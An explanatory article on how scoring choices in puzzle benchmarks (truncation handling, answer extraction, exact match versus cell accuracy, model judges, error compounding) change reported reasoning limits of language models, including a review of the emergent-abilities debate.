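# Scoring rules for puzzle benchmarks and how they shape reported reasoning limits

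## How a puzzle answer becomes a score

A puzzle benchmark is a set of logic or planning puzzles with known answers that researchers use to test how well a language model reasons. A language model is a program that replies to text with text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The puzzles vary in size, and a small one may have four blanks to fill while a large one has thirty-six. Researchers give the model many puzzles of each size, score the replies with a second program, and plot how the score falls as the puzzles grow. Papers often present the size at which the score drops as a limit on the model's reasoning.

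A reported reasoning limit depends partly on the model and partly on the scoring. Seven correct blanks out of nine is a failure if only complete solutions count, but a decent result if each blank earns credit. A model that runs out of tokens before it writes an answer may have been reasoning correctly, and someone has to decide how to score its response. Decisions like these make up a benchmark's scoring rule, which is unrelated to the "proper scoring rules" that statisticians use to grade probability forecasts.

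### Why researchers generate puzzles

Older tests of reasoning mostly used fixed sets of exam-style questions. Models now score near the top of many of them, and *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a move towards tests whose difficulty can be raised in controlled steps. Generated puzzles suit this well. The running example below comes from *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,000 logic grid puzzles, also called zebra puzzles or Einstein's riddle. Each puzzle has a row of N houses and M attributes, such as name, drink and hobby. Each attribute has N possible values, and each value belongs to exactly one house.

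The generator starts with the answer, a grid filled at random. It lists the clues that are true of that grid, then removes them one at a time. After each removal, a solver (a program that searches for every solution to a set of logical constraints) checks that the remaining clues still allow only the original grid. The generator stops when removing any other clue would allow a second solution. The finished puzzle has exactly one answer, and nobody has to work it out by hand.

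N and M set the size of a puzzle. The values of one attribute can be arranged across N houses in N! ways (N factorial, or N × (N−1) × … × 1), so the whole grid has (N!)^M possible fillings before the clues rule any out. That is 4 for two houses and two attributes, 216 for three and three, 331,776 for four and four, and about 1.4 × 10^17 for six and six. The benchmark covers all 25 combinations from 2×2 to 6×6, with 40 puzzles of each. An earlier blog post by Lin, Le Bras and Choi (2024), also titled *ZebraLogic*, gives one person's average solving times as about 15 seconds for a 2×2 puzzle, a minute and a half for a 3×3, and 10 to 15 minutes for a 4×4. Size is only a rough guide to difficulty because two grids of the same size can need very different amounts of trial and error, so Lin and colleagues also count how often a standard solver reaches a contradiction and has to backtrack.

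In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) give further reasons for using puzzles. The prompt contains all the rules, so a model needs no outside knowledge, and a simulator can check a solution exactly. They also hope to avoid contamination, meaning test questions that were in the model's training data. Puzzles only partly achieve this. A freshly generated grid is new to any model, but Shojaee and colleagues accept that training data probably includes standard solution methods for the classic puzzles they chose.

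### A puzzle with nine cells

The example that Lin and colleagues use to explain their benchmark has three houses, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. The people are Arnold, Eric and Peter; the drinks are milk, tea and water; the hobbies are cooking, gardening and photography. There are six clues:

1. Arnold does not live in house 1.
2. Eric is the milk drinker.
3. The photographer does not live in house 1.
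4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold is the water drinker.
6. The milk drinker does not live in house 2.

The milk is the easiest place to start. The milk drinker has a neighbour on the left (clue 4), which rules out house 1, and clue 6 rules out house 2. So the milk is in house 3, where Eric lives (clue 2), and the cook is in house 2 (clue 4). Arnold cannot be in house 1 (clue 1) or in Eric's house, so he is in house 2 and Peter is in house 1. Arnold drinks water, so Peter drinks tea. Photography and gardening remain for houses 1 and 3, and clue 3 determines which belongs to each house.

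| | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Peter | Arnold | Eric |
| Drink | tea | water | milk |
| Hobby | gardening | cooking | photography |

The answer has nine entries, or cells, and a scoring program can check each one separately. If a model swaps Peter's and Eric's hobbies but gets everything else right, two cells are wrong and the other seven are correct.

### A puzzle answered in moves

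Other puzzles require a sequence of actions that depend on each other. In the Tower of Hanoi, one of the four puzzles that Shojaee and colleagues used, a stack of disks starts on the leftmost of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to the rightmost peg one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles its length.

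For three disks, numbered from the smallest, the seven moves are: disk 1 to the right peg, disk 2 to the middle, disk 1 to the middle, disk 3 to the right, disk 1 to the left, disk 2 to the right, disk 1 to the right. If only the first move changes, so that disk 1 goes to the middle, that move is still legal, but the second would put disk 2 on top of the smaller disk 1, and the third would take disk 1 from the right peg, which is empty. Six of the seven destinations still match a correct solution. If a simulator skips every illegal move and plays the rest, disk 1 ends up alone on the right peg and the two larger disks stay on the left.

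Real responses go wrong in the same way. *BeyondBench* (2025) prints a seven-disk attempt by a small model, Qwen3-4B, and annotates the first 22 moves as correct. Move 23 is illegal, but the model continued for another 40 moves and then wrote that all the disks had arrived.

It is unclear how much credit the first 22 moves deserve. This question does not arise in the house puzzle, where a wrong cell does not affect its neighbours.

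### From raw output to a curve

Between the model's text and a published curve there are several steps, and a benchmark author makes a choice at each of them.

A model has to stop generating its response before the response can be scored. Models write in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word or part of a longer one, and whoever runs the test sets an output limit, the maximum number of tokens the model may generate for one puzzle. Many current models write out a long stretch of reasoning before they answer, and the limit usually covers that reasoning too. Because the answer comes last, a tight limit cuts it off first. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how reasoning goes wrong inside long responses, allowed 8,192 tokens on the ZebraLogic puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues allowed 64,000 on their puzzles, and *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark of structured argument,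 used 65,536 in one of its evaluations. Software that serves models normally records why the text ended. In Anthropic's interface, for example, "end_turn" marks a response the model finished on its own, and "max_tokens" marks one that hit the limit (Anthropic, *Stop reasons and fallback*). A scorer who discards this label can't tell a cut-off response from a badly written one.

Next a program extracts the answer from the surrounding text. Lin and colleagues ask for JSON, a plain-text format with labelled fields, and show the model one solved puzzle as an example. A correct reply to the running example contains a field for house 2 with the name Arnold, the drink water and the hobby cooking. Shojaee and colleagues search the text for a list of moves, strip out any comments, and tidy the notation. *PetriBench* (2026), whose answers are numbers or true/false values, looks for the words "Final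 Answer:" and, if they are missing, takes the last standalone value of the right type. Extraction only identifies the answer, without checking whether it is correct, and a poor extractor can miss a correct answer.

The program then checks the answer. For the house puzzle, it can compare nine cells with the stored grid. Because the solution is unique, this gives the same result as testing the grid against the rules and all six clues. Move puzzles often have many valid solutions, so they need a rule checker, a program that tests the answer against the puzzle's rules instead of a stored answer. Shojaee and colleagues' Tower of Hanoi simulator plays the moves in order. For each move, it checks that the pegs exist, that the source peg has a disk, that the named disk is on top, and that it will not land on a smaller one. At the end, it compares the pegs with the goal. A valid solution with unnecessary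 moves still passes because Shojaee and colleagues do not grade for length.

The way answers are checked can change a model's score considerably. Li and colleagues also tested models on PlanBench, a set of planning problems in which the model must, for example, restack blocks into a given arrangement. They replayed each plan from the starting position to see whether it worked. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, produced a valid plan in 57.1% of attempts, but matched the benchmark's single stored plan in only 27.5% of attempts. Checking only for a match with the stored plan would have rejected about half of the valid plans.

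After checking the answer, the program assigns credit. Whole-solution accuracy, the share of puzzles in which every part of the answer is correct, gives the grid with swapped hobbies a zero. Cell accuracy, the share of individual entries that are correct, gives it 7/9, or 78%. Shojaee and colleagues score move sequences strictly, failing an attempt if it contains one incorrect move. General-purpose software also allows partial credit, which is any score between zero and one for an answer that is not completely correct. *Custom Scorers*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's manual for its Inspect evaluation software, lists default values of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a partly correct one, and 0 for a wrong or missing one. The puzzle itself does not determine the value 0.5, and a benchmark's designer has to explain the basis for any partial credit.

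The manual page *Scoring & Metrics* for the LM Evaluation Harness, another widely used testing program, describes averaging in two stages. If the model attempted each puzzle several times, the program first reduces those attempts to one score per puzzle, by default keeping only the first attempt. Then it combines the scores of all the puzzles. Choices at either stage can raise the result. Lin and colleagues ran most models once per puzzle, with settings that remove randomness; OpenAI's o1 did not allow those settings, so they ran it three times and took the best result. Whether the denominator of the average includes unreadable and cut-off responses can also change a score by tens of percentage points.

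The last step is to group the scores by puzzle size and find the failure threshold, which is the size at which the score falls below a stated level, such as 50%. If a hypothetical model solves 36 of 40 puzzles at 3×3, 18 of 40 at 4×4 and 4 of 40 at 5×5, its whole-solution accuracy is 90%, 45% and 10%, so at the 50% level it fails at 4×4. If four of its 4×4 failures were correct grids that the extraction program could not read, repairing the program would raise the 4×4 score to 22 of 40, or 55%, and move the failure threshold to 5×5 without any change in the model's reasoning.

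### Four outcomes

Every response is correct, wrong, malformed, or truncated. A wrong response is readable but has an incorrect answer, like the grid with the swapped hobbies. A malformed response is complete, but the scoring program cannot read an answer in the required form, for example because the model wrote its solution as prose or left out a bracket. A truncated response is incomplete because the model reached the output limit.

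Li and colleagues publish shares for all three of their tasks, and the results for one model, Qwen3-8B, show how different two failures can be. (In the 24 Game the model must combine four given numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. The shares of wrong answers are what remains after subtracting the other three columns from 100.)

| Task | Output limit (tokens) | Correct (%) | Readable but wrong (%) | Malformed (%) | Truncated (%) |
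|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | 8,192 | 70.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 27.0 |
| 24 Game | 8,192 | 78.0 | 4.2 | 10.8 | 7.0 |
| PlanBench | 16,000 | 25.6 | 73.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

On the house puzzles, about nine in ten failures are responses cut off at the 8,192-token limit. The model rarely finished a grid and got it wrong, so its 30% failure rate reflects the token limit at least as much as errors in logic. These figures don't show how many of the unfinished grids it would have solved with a higher limit. On PlanBench, nearly every failure is a finished, readable plan that does not work. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these two kinds of failure.

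The table makes the groups look more distinct than they are. Li and colleagues label a 24 Game answer "invalid" if it uses the wrong numbers, even when the expression is readable. By the definition above, such an answer is wrong rather than malformed, so the 10.8% is an upper bound on malformed output. *MindTopo* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, also counts a response as a format failure if its reasoning arrives at one value and its answer field contains another. A scoring program can read these responses, so they also belong with the wrong answers.

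A model may state its answer and then hit the length limit while still checking it. PetriBench gives credit if the truncated text contains a readable, correct answer, and MindTopo applies the label "truncation" only when its program cannot recover an answer. A benchmark that checks the recorded stop reason before looking for an answer would count the same response as truncated. Either order is workable, but readers cannot compare truncation rates between benchmarks that use different orders.

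Some attempts belong in none of the four groups because the testing equipment failed, for example when a server crashed or the scoring code had a bug. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* separates these from the model's own failures. Inspect scores both wrong and badly formatted answers as 0 and includes them in the average, but it leaves out any attempt whose scoring crashed. With one correct answer, one wrong answer and one such crash, the reported accuracy is 1/2 rather than 1/3.

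## Counting only complete solutions

Whole-solution accuracy is the strictest of the common scoring rules, and researchers use it for more than grids. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026), a paper on training models to solve logic puzzles, also applies it to Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which some characters always lie and the rest always tell the truth. The model has to identify every character as a liar or a truth-teller. A benchmark author who adopts this rule still has to decide what counts as a matching answer.

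### What counts as a correct answer

The simplest test compares the model's answer with a stored one, character by character. This works if the puzzle has a single solution and there is only one way to write it. PlanBench problems can have more than one valid plan, and the stored plans matched only about half of the valid plans that Qwen3-32B produced. Word puzzles can have the same problem. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) covers 58 New York Times puzzles in which the player builds words from a fixed set of letters. No model broke the letter rule in any of the 39 configurations tested, but some of the answers marked wrong were ordinary English words that the newspaper's editors had left off their lists.

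Alternative solutions are sometimes too rare to matter. *The Shared Word* (2026) uses Dutch puzzles in which the player looks for one word that fits three clues. The paper reviews 532 distinct answers that the scoring program had marked wrong and finds only three that it should have accepted.

Differences in wording can cause larger errors. "E", "The letter E" and "letter e." are the same answer to a person but three different strings to a program. Scoring programs therefore often normalise answers before comparing them, by converting them to lower case, stripping punctuation and removing phrases such as "the answer is". Too much normalisation can make a program accept wrong answers. For example, a program that deletes every hyphen will accept −5 where the answer is 5. More often, programs normalise too little and reject correct answers. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a collection of riddles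 from many cultures, a comparison that ignored only capitalisation missed about 47% of the answers that human and model reviewers eventually accepted. Review raised the scores of weaker models proportionally more, and it moved Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking from fifth place to third.

A rule checker avoids both problems because it accepts any answer that obeys the rules, but it can only enforce the rules that its programmer included. Suppose a checker for the nine-cell puzzle tests only the six clues, and a model writes "gardening" for both house 1 and house 3. The grid breaks no clue. It even satisfies the clue that the photographer does not live in house 1, because it contains no photographer. The checker accepts this wrong answer because its programmer left out the rule that each hobby belongs to exactly one house.

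*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment on the paper by Shojaee and colleagues, criticizes the scoring of Blocks World, one of that paper's four puzzles. The instruction is to find the minimum sequence of moves that rearranges some stacks of blocks, but the checker tests only whether the plan works. Lawsen objects that a model which takes the instruction literally will attempt a much harder problem than the one it gets credit for, because finding the shortest plan is NP-hard (no known method is fast on every large case), while a fast method exists for finding a nearly shortest one. A rule checker also fails every answer to a puzzle that has no solution, as happened with some of the river-crossing puzzles in Shojaee and colleagues' paper.

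### Using a model as the judge

Riddles have no rules that a program can test, and their answers can be worded in many ways, so Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) had to find another way to score them in *PUZZLING-BENCH*. The benchmark contains 23,777 puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where people post riddles, ciphers, logic grids and wordplay for others to solve. The person who posts a puzzle normally knows the answer and marks the reply that gets it right, so each puzzle comes with an answer its author accepted. For the main comparison, nine models attempted the same 255 text-only puzzles.

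Scoring has two stages. First, a program normalises the model's answer and compares it with a short reference answer. Normalisation turns "forty-two" into 42, for example, and treats 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. If the answers don't match, a second language model (Claude Opus 4.8, from Anthropic) acts as judge. The judge receives the puzzle, the short reference, the full accepted answer and the new answer, and decides whether the two answers give the same solution. It has instructions to reject an answer that hedges between several options. If a puzzle has several parts, all of them must be right.

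String matching, the first stage, accepts only 45 to 60% of the answers that the two stages together count as correct, depending on the model. The nine models would score between 16.9% and 42.8% by string matching alone, and they score between 28.3% and 74.8% with the judge. The answer to one riddle is "letter E". Claude Opus 5.5 wrote "The letter E", which passed the first stage, but GPT-6.1 Sol wrote "E" and needed the judge. String matching is also a poor way to rank models because the share of correct answers it accepts varies by model. Two models that both score 60% with the judge could score 27% and 36% without it.

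The judge decides about half of every score, and Sharma and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters. They had two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, grade the same 1,540 answers. Each pair of judges agreed on 95 to 97% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. Changing the judge shifted no model's accuracy by more than 1.6 percentage points, and no judge favoured models from its own company by as much as one point. Smaller judges did much worse. Llama-3.1-8B was 14 points more lenient than Opus 4.8, and Qwen3-14B was 8 points stricter.

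Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people, and Sharma and colleagues report no human check of the verdicts. They acknowledge that all three judges could misread the same correct answer. A person did check 50 of the reference answers and found 5 wrong under the first method, which took the reference from the first hidden "spoiler" block of the accepted reply. That block sometimes contained a step in the reasoning instead of the solution. For one cipher puzzle, the method stored a remark about the type of cipher when the solution was the word "TRON". Better references changed scores by up to 2.8 points, more than any change of judge did. They lowered the stronger models' scores, because incomplete references had let the judge accept partial answers to puzzles with several parts. The benchmark does not yet correct for puzzles with more than one valid answer, which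 an author familiar with the site estimates are about 5% of the total.

### Why whole-solution accuracy falls with size

Grids like ZebraLogic's have a unique solution and a fixed format, so there is little dispute about which answers are correct. Whole-solution accuracy still depends heavily on how many entries a model must get right in the same grid.

Suppose a model gets each cell right with probability q, and an error in one cell makes errors in the others no more or less likely. The chance that two given cells are both right is q × q, and the chance that all L cells are right is q^L. Whole-solution accuracy reaches 50% when q^L = 0.5. Taking logarithms of both sides gives L × ln q = ln 0.5, so

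L = ln 0.5 / ln q.

| Accuracy per cell (q) | 9 cells | 16 cells | 25 cells | 36 cells | Cells at which half the puzzles fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 63% | 44% | 28% | 16% | 13.5 |
| 0.98 | 83% | 72% | 60% | 48% | 34 |
| 0.99 | 91% | 85% | 78% | 70% | 69 |

On square grids with a 50% threshold, the model with 95% cell accuracy passes at 3×3 and fails at 4×4. The 98% model passes up to 5×5 and narrowly fails at 6×6. The 99% model passes every size in ZebraLogic. Reporting only whole-solution accuracy would give three different limits for models whose cell accuracies differ by at most four percentage points.

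The same formula appears in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), a study of how many steps a model can carry out without a mistake. When q is close to 1, the 50% point is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Raising per-step accuracy from 95% to 96% adds only 3 or 4 steps, but raising it from 98% to 99% adds about 35. Sinha and colleagues conclude that progress can look slow on short tasks while the length of task a model can finish is growing quickly.

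The decline looks more abrupt in some puzzles than in others. When size is measured in cells, q^L falls in a smooth curve. But the number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles with each disk. With 99% accuracy per move, the formula gives 73% for five disks, 53% for six, 28% for seven and 8% for eight. Plotted against the number of disks, these scores look like a collapse, although the assumed accuracy per move never changes.

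Lawsen considers an extreme case in which an answer is 10,000 tokens long and every token has to be right. A model with 99.99% accuracy per token would succeed less than 37% of the time, and one with 99.9% accuracy less than 0.005% of the time. He objects to treating such figures as a law about language models, since the calculation assumes that a model cannot detect a problem and adapt. The objection is fair, because a model that catches and repairs an error before giving its final answer can do far better than its raw error rate suggests.

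### When errors come in groups

The formula also assumes that errors are independent. If they are, a model with 90% cell accuracy on 36-cell puzzles solves 0.9^36 of them, or about 2%. If it instead gets every cell wrong in a tenth of the puzzles and makes no mistakes in the others, it solves 90%. If every puzzle has three or four wrong cells, it solves none.

The rules of the house puzzle force some errors to occur together. Each value appears exactly once in its attribute's row. A model that follows this rule can't get exactly one cell wrong, because the value that belongs there must be in another cell, which is then wrong too. This alone can considerably change the share of puzzles solved at a given cell accuracy. Suppose the 36 cells form 18 pairs, and the model's only mistake is to swap the two values in a pair, which it does 10% of the time. Cell accuracy is still 90%, but the model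 solves 0.9^18 of the puzzles, or 15%.

Reasoning errors tend to produce larger groups of wrong cells. In the nine-cell puzzle, suppose the model overlooks the clue that the milk drinker does not live in house 2, and puts the milk there, along with Eric, who drinks it. The cook must live directly to the left, in house 1. Arnold cannot live in house 1, so the model puts him and his water in house 3. Missing this one clue makes at least six of the nine cells wrong.

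Puzzles of the same size also differ in difficulty. If a model fills every cell correctly in half of the 36-cell puzzles and has independent 90% accuracy on each cell in the other half, its average cell accuracy is 95%. The table gives 16% solved for that accuracy, but the model actually solves 51%. When errors within each puzzle are independent, differences between puzzles always make the true solve rate higher than the formula predicts. Differences between the cells of one puzzle have the opposite effect. If eight cells out of nine are certain and the last is a coin toss, average cell accuracy is 94%. The formula predicts that the model solves about 60% of such puzzles, but it solves 50%.

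For these reasons nobody can calculate whole-solution accuracy from average cell accuracy. Still, q^L is a useful baseline. If a model has 90% cell accuracy on 36-cell puzzles and solves 40% of them, it solves far more than it would if its errors were independent. Its errors are all in the other 60% of puzzles, which average six wrong cells each.

### Errors over a long series of steps

Errors in a grid puzzle come from reasoning that is hard to observe, but Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which every step is visible. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a hundred common words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, and added it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the dictionary.

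All but the two smallest of the seven models in the main test were almost perfect on the first turn, but accuracy then fell quickly. Even Qwen3-32B, the best of them, had a less than even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, its chance would have taken about 69 turns to fall to even. Part of the difference may be that the first turn is unusually easy, since the total starts at zero and there is nothing to add. But accuracy also kept falling in later turns, so a constant q does not describe these models.

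To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. When the earlier answers were all correct, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text was itself a problem. The largest models in this test, with over 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stayed nearly perfect. But the more errors the earlier answers contained, the more mistakes all of these models made, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. It did not affect the "thinking" versions of Qwen3, which write out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong.

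*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) notes that this experiment had no environment outside the conversation, so it could not separate the effect of reading about an error from the effect of working in a world where the error has consequences.

Self-conditioning lowers scores that give credit for each step, but it has less effect on whole-solution accuracy. Under a strict rule, the first uncorrected error reduces the score to zero, so later errors don't change it. For a model that does not correct itself, the q in q^L should therefore be its accuracy on steps where every earlier step was correct. An average over all steps includes the less accurate steps after the first mistake, so it underestimates the model's ability to finish a long task.

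A falling success curve does not show whether the error rate is rising. Serval (2026) makes this point in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* and measures the error rate at each step instead. In his test, Qwen3-8B processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it updated a counter, added two numbers and flagged any code it had seen before. The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps. The error rate for the other work on each record stayed below 0.5% per step on his main machine, with no clear trend, but mistakes about repeated codes rose from about 0.2% of steps in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Part of this rise came from the test's design, because codes can reappear after a long gap only late in the test. Larger puzzles may similarly have harder cells as well as more of them.

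Serval also shows how one error can spread. At one point he secretly added 10 to the counter in the model's record. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. It added 1 correctly at each later step, so every number it wrote after that was wrong. A scorer who checks the steps would find one error, and one who compares the numbers with a stored list would find dozens, but whole-solution accuracy is zero either way.

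Small differences in accuracy per step also explain some very large differences between models on long tasks. In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues gave each model all the words in one message and looked for the longest list that it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The result was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all models from 2025. If errors were independent, these lengths would correspond to accuracies of 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81% per word, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points would produce an eighteenfold difference in length.

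### The debate about emergent abilities

A debate about model size made widely known the idea that a strict score can make a gradual change look sudden. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models scored close to zero and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it from the trend in smaller models. This worried some researchers because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

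Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of these jumps came from the scoring. They observe that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, usually falls smoothly as models grow, so the chance p of getting one token right rises smoothly too. If a task requires L correct tokens, accuracy is about p^L. This is the formula from the table, except that L stays fixed while p improves. For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 lifts accuracy from 3% to 17% to 59%, and the last step looks like a sudden jump. The expected number of wrong tokens falls steadily over the same range, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Schaeffer and colleagues offer the formula as an approximation and acknowledge that token errors are not independent.

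"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When only whole answers counted, accuracy on the longer problems jumped as the models got larger. The jump disappeared when the same outputs were scored by edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to reach the right answer. Testing on more problems also showed that the small models scored above zero, but their accuracy was too low to show up in a small test.

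Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks scored in various ways. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under just two scoring rules: exact match, and a multiple-choice score that gives full credit if the model gives the right option the highest probability and none otherwise. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jumps disappeared when the researchers replaced the multiple-choice score with the Brier score, which uses the probability that the model gave to each option. They also created a jump deliberately. A small network gradually learned to classify handwritten characters, but it seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when they gave credit only for getting several characters right in a row.

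Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They scored three generative tasks with several measures that give partial credit for text resembling the right answer, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that two of these measures, BLEU and ROUGE, are also sharp. In their simulations, a slight increase in the error rate makes the score drop steeply.

Later results are harder to attribute to the scoring rule. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested models on two large multiple-choice exams throughout training, measuring ordinary accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the correct option. All three began to improve only once the training loss had fallen below a certain level. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained the same kind of model many times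 from different random starting points. On addition problems, the results fell into clusters instead of spreading evenly. Exact match alone might have caused this, but the clusters remained when the researchers replaced it with a continuous counterpart, the model's loss on the worst token in the answer.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, also criticises the way Schaeffer and colleagues searched BIG-Bench for jumps. Their emergence score divides the full range of results by a typical step between neighbouring model sizes. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get (90 − 5)/10 = 8.5, which is below the cut-off for emergence even though the last step is 70 percentage points.

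Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported cases of emergent abilities came from the analysis, not that such abilities are impossible. That claim has held up well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, accepts that the scoring rule explains some reported jumps. It also lists work that found sharp changes in continuous scores and in models' internal workings during training. It is still unclear which sudden improvements reflect a real change inside the model.

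The debate concerns larger models, but the same caution applies to puzzle benchmarks, which usually hold the model fixed and make the puzzles larger. Under q^L, whole-solution accuracy drops steeply as puzzles grow even if the model's accuracy per entry is constant, so the drop alone is poor evidence that the model's reasoning breaks down at a particular size. The evidence is much stronger if accuracy per cell or per step falls at the same size.

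### Reasons to score only complete solutions

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute over whether strict scoring distorts results is partly about what it means to master a task. A model that gets most of the digits right in every sum has learned something about addition, but nobody could use it to keep accounts. If a benchmark is meant to test whether a model can do the task, whole-solution accuracy measures exactly that, and a sudden rise in usefulness may be real even when the underlying skill has improved gradually.

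How much one error matters depends on the task. In the three-disk Tower of Hanoi example, changing one move kept the tower from reaching the right peg. Wei and colleagues similarly consider exact match the only sensible score for unscrambling words. A model that returns the right letters in the wrong order has only produced another scrambled word. The argument for counting only complete solutions is weaker in the house puzzle, because a grid with two hobbies swapped still has the correct names and drinks, which a person could use.

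Strict scoring also gives almost no credit for guessing. A random guess solves the nine-cell grid about once in 216 tries, and a 4×4 grid almost never. But on average it gets a third of the cells right in the smaller puzzle and a quarter in the larger one.

*Grid-Bench* (2026), which asks models to predict how a grid of cells will change over time, gives an even clearer example. A program that ignores the rules and copies the starting grid never produces a completely correct answer on the benchmark's 960 main puzzles. But after 16 time steps, on the 192 puzzles for which GPT-5.6 Sol gave a valid answer, copying gets 63% of the cells right, and filling the grid with zeros gets 48.5% right.

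Because it is so strict, whole-solution accuracy provides very little information about models that are far from solving a puzzle. If errors on 36 cells are independent, a model with 80% cell accuracy solves about 0.03% of puzzles, and one with 90% solves about 2%. ZebraLogic has 40 puzzles of that size. The first model would almost certainly solve none of them, and the second would have about a 40% chance of solving none, so both could easily get the same score. More puzzles would help, as they did for Schaeffer and colleagues, but the better model would need more than 400 of them to solve ten.

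## Counting correct cells or variables

Counting correct cells can separate weak models that have similar whole-solution accuracy. ZebraLogic's forty 6×6 puzzles contain 1,440 cells, so a model with 80% cell accuracy gets about 1,152 right and one with 90% gets about 1,296. The method also works for puzzles without a grid, such as Knights and Knaves, where a scorer can count the characters that the model identifies correctly.

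Cell scores are harder to interpret. A score of 70% of cells correct can mean different things on two benchmarks, because they average differently or because guessing raises the score more on one than on the other.

### Two ways to average

A pooled average divides the number of correct cells across all puzzles by the total number of cells. A puzzle average calculates the share of correct cells in each puzzle, then averages those shares. Suppose a model fills a 2×2 grid perfectly and gets 9 of the 36 cells right in a 6×6 grid. The pooled average is 13/40, or 32.5%. The puzzle average is the mean of 100% and 25%, or 62.5%.

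Pooling the cells from all puzzles and averaging the cell accuracy of each puzzle are both legitimate, and they give the same result when all the puzzles have the same size. In a mixed set, the pooled average gives a 6×6 puzzle nine times the weight of a 2×2, so it can fall below whole-solution accuracy. For example, a model that solves a 2×2 puzzle and gets every cell of a 6×6 wrong has solved half of the puzzles, but its pooled cell accuracy is only 10%. The puzzle average cannot fall below whole-solution accuracy on the same set of responses, because each solved puzzle contributes 100% and each failed one contributes at least zero.

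### What a guess earns

Suppose a model ignores the clues and assigns the N values of each attribute to the N houses at random, one per house. Each value has a 1/N chance of landing in the right house, so the model gets one value per attribute right on average. Its expected share of correct cells is therefore 1/N, regardless of the number of attributes. This chance level is 50% for two houses and 17% for six.

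In ZebraLogic, N and M each run from 2 to 6, and every combination is equally common. A guesser's puzzle average is the mean of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, which is 29%. Its pooled average is 25%, because on average it gets 4 cells right per puzzle and a puzzle has 16 cells.

Chance levels like these can bend a curve. A guesser's cell accuracy falls from 50% to 17% as the number of houses grows from two to six, although its ability is the same throughout (it has none). The usual correction starts from a model that knows a share k of the cells and guesses the others with a success rate of c. Its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives

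k = (a − c) / (1 − c).

If scores are rescaled so that random guessing averages 0% and a perfect model gets 100%, a raw score of 50% becomes 0% on puzzles with two houses, 25% with three and 40% with six.

The know-or-guess assumption doesn't quite hold for house puzzles, because working out some cells improves the guesses about the rest. A model that has worked out one of three drinks and guesses the order of the other two gets two right on average. The formula corrects this score from 2/3 to 1/2, although the model had worked out only a third of the drinks. A score of 1/2 still makes sense, because placing two drinks determines the third, so the model had worked out one of the two drinks it needed to.

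### Cells that the puzzle gives away

In Sudoku, counting the cells that are already filled in can greatly inflate a score. The solver completes a 9×9 grid so that each row, column and 3×3 box contains every digit from 1 to 9, and some digits are given at the start. Suppose 30 of the 81 cells are given. A model that copies them and picks a random digit for each of the other 51 gets 30 + 51/9, or about 36 cells right, which is 44%. If it instead fills each row's blanks with the missing digits in random order, it gets one blank cell right per row on average, for a total of 39 cells, or 48%. Neither strategy solves the puzzle, and scoring only the blank cells lowers their scores to 11% and 18%.

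House puzzles have no printed cells, but some clues state a cell's value directly. A model can copy "The tea drinker lives in House 3" straight into its answer. With six houses, a model that copies one such clue for an attribute and guesses the other five values gets two of the six right on average, twice the chance level. Lin and colleagues set their generator to pick these clues for removal more often than others, but some remain. A score slightly above 1/N may therefore come from copying clues without any deduction.

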